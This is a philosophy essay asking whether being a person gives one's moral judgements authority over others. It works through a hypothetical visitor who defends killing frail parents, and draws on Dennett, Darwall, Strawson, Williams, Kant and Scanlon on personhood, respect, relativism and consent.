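# Personhood, moral authority and the value of considering another's moral arguments

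## What is a person, and what kinds of moral authority are there?

In ethics, a person is a being that can hold values, give and ask for reasons, and be responsible for its actions. Most moral theories give persons rights, and people commonly feel that a person's moral views should carry some weight. How much weight, and for what purposes, is a separate question, because a being can have every moral right and still be badly mistaken about ethics.

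Suppose that a visitor, who may or may not be human, arrives from far away. She speaks her hosts' language fluently, keeps her promises, apologises when she is late, asks people why they do what they do and explains herself when they ask her. Nobody who spends time with her doubts that she is a person. She says that grown children have a duty to kill their parents when the parents become too frail to work, and that her hosts, who nurse their frail parents for years, are neglecting this duty. Her hosts think this would be murder. Must they accept her judgement because a person made it? If not, do they have any reason to hear her out?

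### Two uses of the word "person"

*A Critique of Personhood* (Sapontzis, 1981) distinguishes between descriptive and evaluative uses of the word "person". In the descriptive sense, a person is a kind of thing that is embodied, alive, capable of emotion, and able to start actions of its own and form ideas about the world. This use separates persons from objects, machines, plants, animals and spirits. To call something a person in the evaluative sense is to assign it rights to life, to dignity and to a fulfilling life. This use separates persons from property and mere nature, which people may use as means to their own ends.

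Given these differences, Sapontzis argues, no theory of meaning will turn the two concepts into one. Only a moral argument could show that every being that fits the description also has the rights. He points out that slave owners in the American South denied slaves the standing of persons but guarded against them in ways that nobody guards against cattle, so they evidently knew that the slaves were rational human beings. The visitor's hosts can likewise be quite sure that she fits the description and still need a separate argument for each moral conclusion they draw from it, including any about how much weight her opinions deserve.

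Sapontzis's own descriptive sense is too narrow for her case, though, because he thinks everyday usage reserves it for human beings. On his account, a human body matters as much as intelligence, since people call a human infant a person but not an adult dog, even though the dog behaves more intelligently. He answers the obvious objection that Mr Spock, the Vulcan in *Star Trek*, is a person by saying that Spock is close enough to a strange-looking man, that nobody thinks of space spiders as persons, and that science fiction shows at most what a concept might become. This may be fair as a report on how people talked in 1981, but it gives no reason to deny that a spider that talked, made promises and defended its opinions would be a person. Sapontzis himself goes on to call the moral preference for one's own species a prejudice.

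### What a person has to be able to do

Daniel Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), works with much the same pair of notions and discusses six conditions that a being must meet to be a person in the moral sense. The first three are that it is rational, that others can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to it, and that others treat it as a rational agent. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it meets all three, and he calls such a thing an intentional system. This very large class includes chess computers, since the only good way to play against one is to credit it with information and preferences and expect a sensible move. It also includes, though only barely, a potted ivy that can be described as seeking the light.

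The fourth condition, reciprocity, rules out the ivy. It requires that a person be able to take the same attitude towards others, which means having beliefs and desires about *their* beliefs and desires. Dennett retells the story of a dog that wanted her owner's chair, scratched at the front door as if to go out, and jumped into the chair once he got up. She may have meant to make him falsely believe that she wanted to go out, or she may just have learned that scratching makes him stand.

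The fifth condition, language, is more demanding. Dennett borrows the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis of meaning. On this analysis, a speaker who tells somebody something wants the hearer to respond in some way, to recognise that she wants this, and to respond partly because of that recognition. A man who leaves broken china out for his wife to find may want her to believe that their daughter broke it, but he has not told her so.

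Dennett's last condition for personhood is a special kind of self-consciousness. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, he points out that a being can give its reasons for an action only if it is aware of what it is doing. Others can argue a being into or out of a course of action only if it can take part in giving reasons, and it makes no sense to hold it responsible where it cannot listen to reason. Dennett takes from Harry Frankfurt the idea that persons also want to have some motives rather than others. Acting on such a wish means using persuasion, arguments, threats and bribes on oneself, much as one would on somebody else.

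The conditions build on one another roughly in this order, but Dennett does not claim that they are jointly sufficient. He thinks nothing would satisfy them if they were read strictly, because the concept of a person is an ideal that actual beings approach, and any threshold for counting as a person would be arbitrary. He also argues that creatures are not persons to the extent that their dealings with each other lack justice. Even proof that somebody did wrong knowingly and freely is, in his view, a reason to doubt that they are a person at all.

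The visitor's hosts might use that against her, saying that anyone who thinks such killing is a duty has fallen short of personhood and needs no answer. Dennett's account does little to support this. Everyone, including the hosts, falls short of the ideal somewhere. On his view, any line marking where personhood begins would be arbitrary, so one moral error, even a terrible one, cannot put the visitor below it. She still gives reasons and responds to them, and his account of responsibility rests on that capacity.

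Charles Taylor's *The concept of a person* (2012), in print since 1985, reaches a similar view with a simpler account. Taylor holds that a person has a certain moral status, which rests on having a sense of self, a notion of past and future, and the ability to hold values, make choices and adopt life plans. A being may have these capacities in damaged form and still be a person, so long as it is the kind of being that is in principle capable of them. All of them require a point of view of one's own, from which the choices and plans originate. "A person is a being who can be addressed, and who can reply," Taylor writes. A parrot that recited the visitor's speech about parents would not qualify, because the opinion would not be its own.

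Neither account makes species a condition. Dennett thinks it is easy to imagine persons on other planets who are biologically very different from us. In *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, Laitinen (2007) starts from Taylor's definition and says that Martians would be persons if they had enough of the relevant capacities, and that a person need not even be biologically alive. He also avoids a worrying implication of Dennett's third condition. If being a person depended wholly on how others treat you, a society of racists could cancel people's claims just by ignoring them. Laitinen therefore argues that the basic moral demands come from a person's capacities, and that recognition by others completes a person's standing but does not create those demands.

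Chappell (2011), in *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, objects to using capacities as a test of personhood. People first take a creature for a person, usually because it is human, and then look for reason and feeling in what it does. Nobody checks a stranger for rationality and self-awareness before treating them as a person. A mother who asks her three-day-old baby whether it would like more milk knows that it doesn't understand the question. She still speaks to the child as somebody who can reply, and years of such treatment help the child learn to do so.

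This seems right as an account of how people recognise one another, and it is a useful warning against treating a meeting with the visitor as an inspection. But some of the disagreement is about the word "person". Chappell uses it for every member of the group with the highest moral standing, and in that sense it would be monstrous to exclude babies. If the word instead means a being that can already give reasons and answer for its acts, a newborn is not yet a person, but her moral status is a separate question, so this doesn't settle how anyone may treat her.

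### Status, authority and a hearing

Someone who says that the visitor "has no moral authority" might mean any of four different things: that nobody needs to care what happens to her, that she has no right to tell others what to do, that her opinions are no guide to the truth, or that her hosts are free to stop listening to her.

Something has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Infants are a clear example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, people outside philosophy generally give infants the same full status as adults, though philosophers have struggled to build a theory that does this without giving most animals the same status. Yet an infant cannot settle a question by her say-so, give advice or raise an objection. Sapontzis rejects the common view and proposes that beings earn moral status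 by their virtues, with infants given it in advance. The common view gives the visitor moral status whatever she thinks about parents, whereas his proposal would make her status depend on how good she is.

*Practical authority* is the power to change what others ought to do by one's say-so. For example, if a patient agrees to an operation and later refuses it, the surgeon, who was free to go ahead, now must not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), which deals mainly with states, gives consenting and promising as examples of such "normative powers". Most theorists it discusses agree that a legitimate directive binds because of who issued it, whatever the merits of its content. Similarly, the patient's refusal holds even if the operation would have been the wiser choice. A seven-year-old has full moral status but lacks some of this power, so adults may overrule her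 in some respects for her own good.

A trusted adviser has a different kind of authority, called *epistemic authority*, which means being reliable enough on a question that one's judgement is a reason for others to believe it. Suppose a woman wonders whether she ought to report a colleague's lapse, and asks an older friend whose judgement on such questions has usually proved sound. If the friend says yes, that is some reason to *believe* that she ought to, just as a doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe that one has the disease. But the friend cannot create the obligation by announcing it, and the woman does not wrong her by concluding otherwise. Philosophers disagree about how far such trust should extend in ethics.

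A person can also have a *claim to have their arguments heard*. Suppose a town is about to close a road, and a stranger at the town meeting points out that ambulances use it. She has no vote, and nobody there knows whether her judgement is generally good. The others still owe her an answer to her objection, and asking who she is doesn't answer it. They can meet her claim by listening and replying, whether or not they end up agreeing.

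These four can occur separately in more combinations than the examples show. The patient probably knows far less about surgery than the surgeon, and may refuse without giving an argument. If a state's authority is legitimate, drivers have a duty to keep to the speed limit it sets, though the state may not matter for its own sake and may have chosen the limit badly. A strong chess computer like those Dennett describes can give a player good reason to believe that a move is a mistake, but the player doesn't wrong the computer by switching it off. The stranger would have no power to keep the road open even if everyone in the room thought her objection decisive.

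Philosophers also speak of the authority of morality itself, meaning whatever makes moral requirements bind people in a way that the rules of a child's treehouse club do not. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Authoritative Normativity*, distinguish this from the authority some agents have over the actions of others. The visitor's case is not about the authority of morality itself.

### Judgement, testimony and argument

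What the hosts should do also depends on whether the visitor offers a judgement, testimony or an argument. A *moral judgement* is a verdict that something is right, wrong, good or bad, such as her view that grown children ought to kill their frail parents. She could hold it for years without mentioning it. When she asserts it and expects her hosts to believe it on her word, she gives *moral testimony*. She gives a *moral argument* when she offers reasons that her hosts can assess for themselves, for example that frail parents face years of pain, that nobody can relieve it, and that people ought to end the pain of those they love by whatever means remain. Her hosts may doubt that nobody can relieve the pain, or they may accept everything she says about pain and still deny that it justifies killing, especially if the parents want to live.

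If the hosts find out the next morning that she was only teasing them and believes none of what she said, her testimony becomes worthless, because testimony, as Dennett says of communication generally, relies on the hearer's trust and the speaker's sincerity. But the discovery doesn't change how good her argument is.

Real conversations mix the two. The hosts have never seen the place she comes from, so if she tells them that old people there beg for death, they can only take her word for it or leave the matter open. Her argument then includes testimony about the facts. The hosts can still think through for themselves whether such begging would give anyone a duty to kill.

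## Does being a person mean that one's moral judgements must be accepted?

The visitor's hosts agree that she is a person and that she means what she says about killing frail parents. One of them might still hesitate to contradict her. She has thought about right and wrong just as they have, so what business do they have telling her that she is mistaken? This hesitation seems to rely on a principle, which in its plainest form is:

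> If S is a person and S judges that an act is wrong, then everyone ought to accept that it is wrong.

To accept a judgement here means to believe it, rather than to tolerate it or let S act on it. The principle mentions only judgements that an act is wrong, but its only basis is that a person made the judgement. Someone who judges that an act is *not* wrong is equally a person, so anyone who holds the principle for that reason has to apply it to both kinds of judgement.

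### How the principle leads to a contradiction

Suppose that a frail old man in the hosts' village wants to go on living, and that his grown son could kill him tonight.

1. The visitor is a person, and she judges that this killing would not be wrong.
2. The old man's neighbour is a person, and he judges that it would be wrong.
3. By the principle, everyone ought to accept the visitor's judgement.
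4. By the principle, everyone ought to accept the neighbour's judgement.
5. So everyone ought to accept that the killing would be wrong and that it would not be wrong.
6. That is a contradiction, and nobody ought to accept a contradiction. So the principle is false.

The argument does not depend on which of them is right, only on there being one real disagreement between two persons. Deferring to each other would not help, because if she adopted his view and he adopted hers, they would still disagree, and the principle would then require them to switch back.

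To try to avoid step 5, someone could restrict the principle to judgements that an act is wrong. Everyone would then have to accept that the son does wrong whatever he does tonight, because the visitor also thinks it wrong to leave the old man alive. They would also have to accept that lending at interest, eating pork and teaching girls to read are wrong, since people have condemned each of these at one time or another.

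The principle also has a problem when applied to itself. Suppose the neighbour judges that it is wrong to adopt a moral view just because a person holds it. He is a person, so by the principle everyone ought to accept that it is wrong to do what the principle requires. This argument needs only one dissenter, but it is less secure than the six steps. A defender could reply that adopting a belief is not an act, or that the principle was never about judgements of that sort, though neither reply helps with the case of the old man.

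### Being able to judge and judging correctly

Being a person does not mean that one's moral judgements must be accepted. A being that could make no moral judgements at all would hardly count as a person. But people can have the capacity for moral judgement and still exercise it badly, just as someone who can add can forget to carry the one.

In *Freedom in Belief and Desire*, Pettit and Smith say that people ordinarily suppose there are things they ought and ought not to believe, and assume that they generally respond to what they think they ought to believe. People make similar assumptions about what they desire and do. On this view, a person can fail in two ways. She may fail to believe what she thinks she ought to, as when a mother can't bring herself to believe the evidence against her son, or she may be wrong about what she ought to believe. If making a judgement were enough to make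 it correct, the second kind of failure would be impossible.

When people hold a wrongdoer responsible, they also assume that someone can be capable of moral judgement and still get it wrong. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, looks at the pleas that lead people to give up their resentment. If someone treads on my hand and I learn that he was pushed, I stop resenting the injury but still regard him as a fully responsible agent. Pleas like "he's only a child" or "he's a hopeless schizophrenic" instead lead others to stop making ordinary moral demands on him. So people remain open to full blame only if others regard them as responsible agents.

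Many wrongdoers have known that they were doing wrong. Their cases show that persons can act badly, which is compatible with the principle that a person's moral judgements must be accepted. The harder case for the principle is someone who acts on conviction, such as an inquisitor who burns a heretic and believes that he is doing his duty. If everyone had to accept his judgement, they would have to accept that he did nothing wrong, and there would be nothing to hold him responsible for. An honest moral mistake might excuse him, at least in part, but he would still have made a mistake.

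### "True for her"

A relativist could avoid the contradiction by saying that the killing is permissible "for" the visitor and wrong "for" the neighbour, just as it can be raining in her country and dry in his. The two claims in step 5 would then be compatible, and the visitor and the neighbour wouldn't really disagree.

Whether this rescues the principle depends on what "true for her" means. If it means only that the visitor believes the judgement, that was never in dispute. If it means that the killing is permissible by the standards that she or her society accepts, the neighbour can agree and still think that the son must not kill his father. Accepting this fact about the visitor's standards gives nobody else a reason to share her judgement. If the relativist insists that the neighbour must also adopt the judgement as his own, the neighbour will again hold contradictory judgements, because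 he already holds the opposite one.

Tying moral truth to societies creates a further problem. A woman from the visitor's country might think that the killings there are wrong. By her society's standards she is mistaken, so nobody has to accept her judgement, although she is as much a person as the visitor. This kind of relativism gives authority to the majority or to tradition rather than to the individual persons whom the principle was meant to honour.

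Relativism also appeals to people because it seems to support tolerance, but Bernard Williams argues in *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 book on morality, that it does not. He attacks a view he calls vulgar relativism, which consists of three claims. The first is that "right" can only mean "right for a given society". The second is that "right for a given society" has a functionalist sense, roughly that a practice is valuable to the working of that society. The third is that it is therefore wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. But the third claim uses "wrong" in a sense that is not relative to any society, which the first claim rules out.

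Williams illustrates the slide with human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. People start by saying that sacrifice was right *for* the Ashanti. They then take this to mean that it was right *among* the Ashanti, and finally that outsiders had no business interfering. The theory permits them to say only that non-interference was functionally valuable for the outsiders' own society. They did not mean that, and Williams thinks it very doubtful anyway.

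He also finds it unclear what the functionalist claim counts as the survival of a society. If its values are part of what defines the visitor's society, then it can't survive without them, but this is true by definition and supports nothing. If its survival means that its people live on and have descendants, it could presumably stop killing old parents and still survive. Williams allows for a more interesting possibility between these two, in which people who lose a central practice survive physically but live without roots or hope. Such a finding would matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to do, but it wouldn't settle the decision.

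A relativist might drop the third claim and keep the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports that critics commonly accuse relativists of treating tolerance as a universal norm while denying that universal norms exist. Dropping the claim avoids this charge, but the relativist then loses the argument for tolerance. As Williams points out, if societies can disagree about morality at the deepest level, they can also disagree about how to treat other people's moralities. The visitor's people might believe that they must stop foreigners from nursing their parents, by force if necessary, and the relativist could only say that this is right for them. The hosts' own code may well require tolerance, but then their reason to be tolerant comes from that code and not from relativism.

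Course notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) distinguish relativism, on which many moral codes are equally true, from nihilism, on which none are, and suggest that only nihilism supports anything like the conclusion about tolerance that relativists want. If no moral code is true, then the hosts' condemnation of the visitor isn't true. But the visitor's own judgement isn't true either, so nihilism doesn't support the view that everyone must accept it.

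None of this refutes relativism as a theory of what moral words mean, and Williams doesn't recommend that travellers condemn whatever they find strange. He thinks that someone who sees more of the world may rightly come to see some of his reactions as parochial. He may stop seeing a certain matter as a moral one. Or he may realise that a practice only looked like something he would deplore at home. A missionary, for example, might realise that the men of a polygamous society are not the seedy bigamists he took them for. But Williams denies that these are the only correct reactions, and that people who meet a practice they find inhuman face "an a priori demand of acceptance". Callcut's *Wrestling with relativism* sums up Williams's position similarly: culture and history shape a person's ethics, but it does not follow that everyone is right.

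### Two weaker principles

One could instead keep moral truth as it is and weaken the principle. Perhaps others must accept a person's judgement only on certain matters, such as what a surgeon may do to her body. The neighbour may think the operation is a good idea, but it isn't his body, so others don't have to accept his view as well as the patient's refusal, and the six-step argument cannot begin. This works only if no two people have the say over the same matter. People also disagree about who has the say over what, and if everyone had to accept each person's view of where her own say ends, the contradiction would return. So a defender of this version has to show which matters a person can settle, and why.

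Another option is to replace "ought to accept" with "ought to give some weight to". Two opposed judgements can both carry weight, just as two honest witnesses' statements can when they disagree about the colour of a car. Some people reject even this weaker principle, but one can give their opinion some weight and still think they are wrong. However, being able to make moral judgements doesn't mean that someone makes them well, so this version needs an argument that a person's holding a moral view is some evidence for it.

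Both versions survive the refutation. That only shows that they are consistent, and each still needs an argument of its own.

### Does rejecting a judgement deny that someone is a person?

The visitor might now make the opposite complaint: "If you won't accept what I tell you about right and wrong, you aren't treating me as a person." People say things like this, often when they feel disrespected, and the complaint has some force because persons have a claim to respect.

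Stephen Darwall's 1977 distinction between two kinds of respect helps here. As Lingle explains in *Rethinking Respect*, Darwall wanted to understand how all persons can have a claim to respect, as many moralists hold, when people also think that individuals can deserve respect or fail to deserve it. Recognition respect is a disposition to give appropriate weight to some fact about a thing when deciding what to do, and to limit one's conduct accordingly. In this sense one can respect a colleague's rights without thinking highly of her. Appraisal respect is thinking highly of someone, particularly of her character. It comes in degrees, and people can lose it.

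The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) argues that the respect owed to all persons must be a form of recognition respect. It can't consist in thinking well of them, because not everyone acts rightly or has an equally good character. When the hosts reject the visitor's judgement about parents, they may come to think less of her, or they may decide that she is a decent woman with one dreadful belief. Either way, the disagreement affects only their appraisal of her. They can still keep their promises to her, ask before touching her belongings and refuse to use her merely as a tool.

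She might reply that "appropriate weight" is vague, and that giving appropriate weight to her being a person includes believing what she says about ethics. But this restates the original principle, so it fails for the same reason.

The complaint may draw some of its force from an older idea of respect. In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Mordacci distinguishes hierarchical from egalitarian respect. He argues that the hierarchical notion is fundamental and that mainly the Enlightenment, and Kant in particular, made the decisive shift to the egalitarian meaning. In a hierarchy, a servant who calls his master's moral judgement wrong may well be showing disrespect. Among equals, such disagreement can't count as disrespect, because each would then have to defer to the other.

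Darwall's account may set too low a standard for the hosts, because much of what he calls recognition respect can consist in outward behaviour. Lingle thinks his account leaves it unclear why the two attitudes are both kinds of *respect*, and she proposes a more demanding attitude as the basic case. In her sense, respecting someone means valuing their perspective, being open to its influence, and trying to see things as they do. Her example is Evan, who respects the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. When he disagrees with Anderson, he works hard to understand her reasons. He may reject many of her conclusions, but he still feels the force of her arguments. So even an account that makes openness central to respect does not require agreement.

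Lingle also describes a man called Stony, who admires the virtues of a woman called Saint and trusts that her judgements of him are generally correct. He takes them as he would take a maths tutor's corrections, and he does not care whether she approves of him. Lingle denies that Stony respects her. If this is right, respecting someone neither requires accepting her moral judgements nor follows from accepting them.

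On her account, respect for persons as such means being inclined to take each person's perspective on how people are to live together. For the hosts, this includes considering whether the visitor could reasonably object to how their conduct affects her. Treating her with respect means acting as they would if they had this attitude, whatever they privately feel. Hosts who never wondered how their conduct looked from her side would fall short of this. But they can take her perspective seriously and still conclude that killing the old man would be murder.

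Some ways of rejecting what someone says do set her apart from other persons, and Strawson describes the attitude behind them. He contrasts taking part in a relationship with someone, which leaves one open to feelings like resentment and gratitude, with what he calls the objective attitude. Someone who takes a wholly objective attitude to a man sees him as something to manage, cure or train. Strawson writes that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him," and that though you may negotiate with him, you can at most pretend to reason with him.

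Suppose one host tells the visitor that she is wrong, because the old man wants to live and his son has no right to end his life. Another host nods, says "how interesting", and later asks the others what sort of childhood could have produced such an idea and how they might get her to drop the subject. The first host openly rejects her judgement and argues with her about it. If either host is failing to treat her as a person, it is the second, who doesn't contradict her, and might even have agreed aloud to keep her calm, but is merely managing her.

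The second host could answer that they can only manage somebody who thinks like that. Strawson does allow that the objective attitude is the civilised response to a person who wholly lacks moral sense, meaning someone impervious to things like guilt and the sense of obligation. But the visitor apologises when she is late, and she regards killing frail parents as a *duty*. She has a moral sense, though the hosts think it is badly misguided. Strawson holds that when we condemn an offender, we still view him as a member of the moral community. This is hard to reconcile with Dennett's suggestion that doing wrong knowingly and freely casts doubt on whether someone is a person at all. Strawson's account fits the hosts' situation better, since they want her to answer for what she says.

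Williams makes a similar observation about Cortés's men, who were horrified when they came upon the temples in Mexico where the Aztecs sacrificed human beings. He thinks it absurd to call this reaction merely parochial or self-righteous. In his view, it indicated that they regarded the Aztecs as men and not as wild animals, though their conduct did not always indicate this.

The hosts may need both attitudes. Strawson says the two are deeply opposed but don't completely exclude each other. People sometimes look at normal adults objectively too, for reasons of policy or to escape the strain of involvement, though they can't do so for long. If the hosts fear that the visitor will act on her view, they can post someone at the old man's door and still keep arguing with her.

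## What can a person settle simply by saying so?

The old man in the hosts' village has a say over his own beard that nobody else has. If he tells the barber to leave it alone, the barber must, even though the neighbour thinks he would look better without it and the visitor thinks it unhygienic. On matters like this, it seems that other people must accept a person's word. This is the best case for thinking that personhood brings some authority. The old man has his say because he is a person and the beard is his, not because he is wise, good or well informed.

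### How a few words can change a duty

People often change each other's duties without exercising any authority. A man who falls into a river gives everyone on the bank a duty to help him, but only by changing the facts, and they would have the same duty if someone had pushed him. A neighbour who tells a visitor that she may come into his house does exercise authority, because entering would have been trespassing until he said yes, and nothing else has changed.

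According to *Normative powers* (Pruss, 2022), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that a normative power of this sort changes things "normatively" and not "causally". To explain this, Pruss suggests that promising takes only the ordinary ability to speak, but that in the right context, having said the words is part of what *being* obliged consists in. Similarly, when a queen's move ends a chess game, the move doesn't cause checkmate a moment later but is itself checkmate in that position.

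A person can lift a duty that others have towards him by consenting, or keep it in place by refusing. Someone who makes a promise takes on a duty and gives the other person control over it. Suppose the visitor promises to help the neighbour bring in his hay on Saturday. According to *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025), she has assured him that she will come *unless he consents* to her not coming. He can release her for any reason or none, but a village elder who thinks she deserves a day off can't release her, however good his reasons are.

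Raz says that promises create "content-independent" reasons. The visitor has a reason to help with the hay because she promised to, and she would have had the same kind of reason to mend the fence if she had promised that instead. If a friend had merely argued that she should help because rain was coming, the strength of her reason would have depended on how likely the rain was. Raz also thinks that an authoritative directive gives "pre-emptive" reasons, which replace some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. A driver who accepts the authority of a speed limit doesn't work out afresh on each empty road whether to go faster.

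There are limits to what anyone can create in this way. The visitor could not acquire a duty to kill the old man by promising his son that she would. Scanlon's principle covers only acts that are permissible as far as the promiser can tell. He also allows exceptions where breaking a promise is the only way to help someone in serious need, though he doubts that anyone can say in the abstract how serious the need must be. But the exceptions can't cover every case in which a third party would gain more than the person who received the promise would lose, because assurances would then be meaningless.

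Normative powers can also fail. Chang (2020) notes in *Do We Have Normative Powers* that promising and consenting seem to require people to communicate their will. So if the neighbour decides to let the visitor off but doesn't tell her, he probably hasn't released her. Consent given under threat is normally worthless. *Normative Uncertainty and Normative Powers* (2020) raises the harder case of someone who agrees to a deal only because of background injustice. For example, a labourer whose landlord has cheated him out of his savings may accept dangerous work that he would otherwise have turned down. Whether his consent has its usual effect is a question for moral argument, and he can't settle it by saying that it does.

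### The patient who refuses

Suppose a woman with two children at school has a tumour, and a surgeon tells her she will probably die within a year unless he removes it. She understands this, asks sensible questions, and is under no pressure from anyone, but she refuses the operation.

A patient's refusal of surgery binds the surgeon even if it is unwise. Otherwise the surgeon would have to judge whether each refusal was wise before honouring it, and the decision would no longer be the patient's.

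But her refusal doesn't settle whether she has chosen wisely or whether refusing is morally right. Her sister may think she is throwing away thirty good years, and the surgeon can tell her the same and try to change her mind. Perhaps she owes it to her children to try to stay alive. If so, she wrongs them by refusing, but the surgeon still has no right to operate.

The patient's decision can conflict with her own moral judgement. She might say, "I know I ought to do this for the children, but I can't face it, so no." The surgeon must then leave her alone, even though she thinks refusing is wrong. Or she might believe that surgery is a sin but freely sign the consent form anyway, in which case he may operate. What he may do depends on what she decides, whatever she thinks of the ethics, so giving her the final say, even over her own body, is not the same as accepting her moral judgements.

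The woman may believe that nobody should have this operation, but that is a judgement about other people, and it doesn't bind the man in the next bed, who wants it.

She also can't decide how far her authority extends just by saying so. A father might announce that his grown daughter's medical treatment is up to him. He is a person and he has said so, but it isn't up to him, for reasons other than what he announced, such as whose body it is and who will have to live in it. Likewise, in the case of frail parents, the old man's refusal to die is enough to forbid his son to kill him. But if another old man asked his son to kill him, people would disagree about whether the request made the killing permissible, and he couldn't settle the matter by asking again.

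### Demands and the second-person standpoint

Stephen Darwall, who distinguished the two kinds of respect, has a theory of where this sort of authority comes from. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2007) illustrates the central idea of his 2006 book with a case in which someone is standing on your foot. You could try to get him to notice your pain and feel sorry for you. He would then see your pain as a bad thing that anyone who can end it has reason to end, and he happens to be in the best position to do so. You might not even have to speak, since a whimper could be enough.

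Alternatively, you could tell him to get off. This gives him a reason that concerns how he is treating you and depends on your being entitled to demand that he stop. If he accepts it, he also has to accept that you may complain if he stays where he is. Darwall calls reasons that depend on what one person may demand of another "second-personal". In a passage quoted in *Theoretical Anarchism*, he counts promises and consent among the acts that give such reasons.

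In making the demand, you claim authority for yourself, but you also assume that the man can see that the demand is valid, at least once you point it out, and that he can hold himself to it. It would make no sense to hold him responsible for ignoring a reason he couldn't appreciate. Darwall concludes that anyone who makes a demand is committed to thinking that both parties have a basic authority to make claims on each other, which they have because they can be accountable to each other.

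He thinks this is true even between a sergeant and a private. When the sergeant orders the private to do ten push-ups, she claims an authority that the private lacks. But by giving an order rather than making a bare threat, she asks him to accept her authority freely and to blame himself if he disobeys without an excuse. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Second-Person Standpoint* explains that if the order is valid and he ignores it, he not only makes a mistake but in some sense wrongs the sergeant.

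The authority to make a demand is different from expertise. Darwall compares demands with advice. If you advise a friend to take her medicine, you can say "trust me" without supposing that she can see why she should, because the reason depends only on whether the medicine will do her good. Suppose a foot surgeon walks past while the man is standing on your foot. She knows far more than you do about foot injuries, and her advice would be worth having. You can waive your complaint by telling the man you don't mind, but she can't waive it for you. Darwall thinks that other people can also object to the man's behaviour, as members of the moral community, but that only the injured person has the special standing to claim compensation, waive it or forgive.

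Darwall also observes that there are requirements nobody has the standing to enforce. People ought not to believe things that contradict what follows from premises they know, but a stranger on a train can't normally demand that you reason logically. He thinks people gain that standing when they try to work out together what to believe. This seems right, and it limits what the visitor can demand. She can tell her hosts to get off her foot, but being a person doesn't entitle her to demand that they share her beliefs about parents. But if they discuss the question with her, each can expect the others not to ignore a contradiction.

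One difficulty with the theory is that a demand may presuppose authority that the speaker doesn't have. If the visitor orders her hosts to stop nursing their parents, she speaks as if she had the right to, and they can reasonably ask where she got it. Darwall also admits that a sceptic could accept his whole analysis of moral obligation and still deny that the reasons it describes are genuine. So although people cannot make demands without assuming that they have authority, this doesn't by itself prove that they have it.

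The other difficulty concerns timing. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a kind of paradox in claiming both that second-personal address gives people reasons they would not otherwise have had and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way. The man on your foot surely ought to have moved before you said anything. Darwall can reply that moral obligations are what people have the *authority* to demand, whether or not anyone demands it. But then your demand mostly reminds the man of a duty he already had. Refusing an operation or releasing someone from a promise is a better example of settling something by saying so, because the words themselves change what the other person ought to do.

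Some philosophers go further and trace all of morality to claims like these. Julian (2017), in *Objectivity and Intersubjectivity in Moral Philosophy*, argues that moral requirements arise from the practical authority that people grant one another within relationships of mutual recognition and accountability, which makes them "co-authors of morality's authority". It might then seem that everyone's moral judgements should help determine what morality requires. Three well-known theories give each person a role roughly like that of a co-author, but they differ in how much depends on people's actual opinions.

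### Kant's lawmakers

Immanuel Kant describes a "kingdom of ends", a community of rational beings in which each member is subject to the moral law and also makes it. Members make law only by acting on maxims that could hold as a law for everyone, and a maxim is not simply an opinion about what is right. Scanlon explains that anyone who acts rationally takes some consideration to be a good enough reason for acting in a certain way in certain circumstances, and Kant's test is whether everyone could accept it as one. Scanlon's example is driving through Harvard Square at five o'clock every Wednesday morning. If everyone did this, there would be a traffic jam, but everyone could accept convenience or habit as reason enough to do it without causing a problem.

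Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. He may sincerely think that being short of money justifies this. But if everyone accepted that it did, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't get his loan. Only judgements that pass this test bind anyone, so his doesn't make law, however many people agree with it. Members of the kingdom of ends never have to outvote each other, because those who legislate as reason requires will all arrive at the same law.

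The test may be harder to apply to the visitor than to the borrower. She would be content for her own children to kill her when she grows frail, so it isn't obvious that she is making an exception for herself. A Kantian would probably answer that a son who kills a father who wants to live treats him as something to be disposed of rather than as an end in himself. Whoever is right, the visitor can't settle the dispute by pointing out that she is a lawmaker too.

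### Scanlon's reasonable rejection

T. M. Scanlon is not convinced by Kant's attempt to derive morality from the conditions of rational agency. He thinks the kingdom of ends appeals to people because it describes a desirable way of living with others. His own test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from his 1998 book, is roughly that an act is wrong if it is ruled out by any set of general principles that nobody could *reasonably* reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement.

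The visitor rejects any principle that forbids killing frail parents, but on Scanlon's view her rejection defeats such a principle only if she has *sufficient reason* for it, given the reasons that people in other positions have for wanting the principle. The old man wants to live. Everyone who expects to grow old also has reason to want some assurance that their children won't kill them, and Scanlon gives this kind of security a good deal of weight. Years of nursing are a heavy burden, which may well affect how much nursing grown children owe, but it is hard to see how that burden could justify rejecting a principle that protects people from being killed.

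Actual acceptance doesn't settle the matter either. A daughter whose family has taught her that her interests don't matter may cheerfully accept a principle under which she does all the nursing and her brothers do none. She could still reasonably reject it. Scanlon now somewhat regrets calling his theory "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. In his view, morality rests on facts about the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles, and people can be wrong about those facts.

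Scanlon contrasts his view with that of Gerald Gaus, who gives people's actual values a bigger role. For Gaus, a principle is justified only if every citizen has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no principle in that area of life. Each citizen's reasons come from her own evaluative standards, including her moral views, so long as others can find them intelligible. Scanlon objects that one person who thought certain people undeserving of help could then block any requirement to help them. Gaus accepts this as a consequence of respecting each person. Scanlon asks how it respects the people who need the help, and it is difficult to see how Gaus could justify the result to them.

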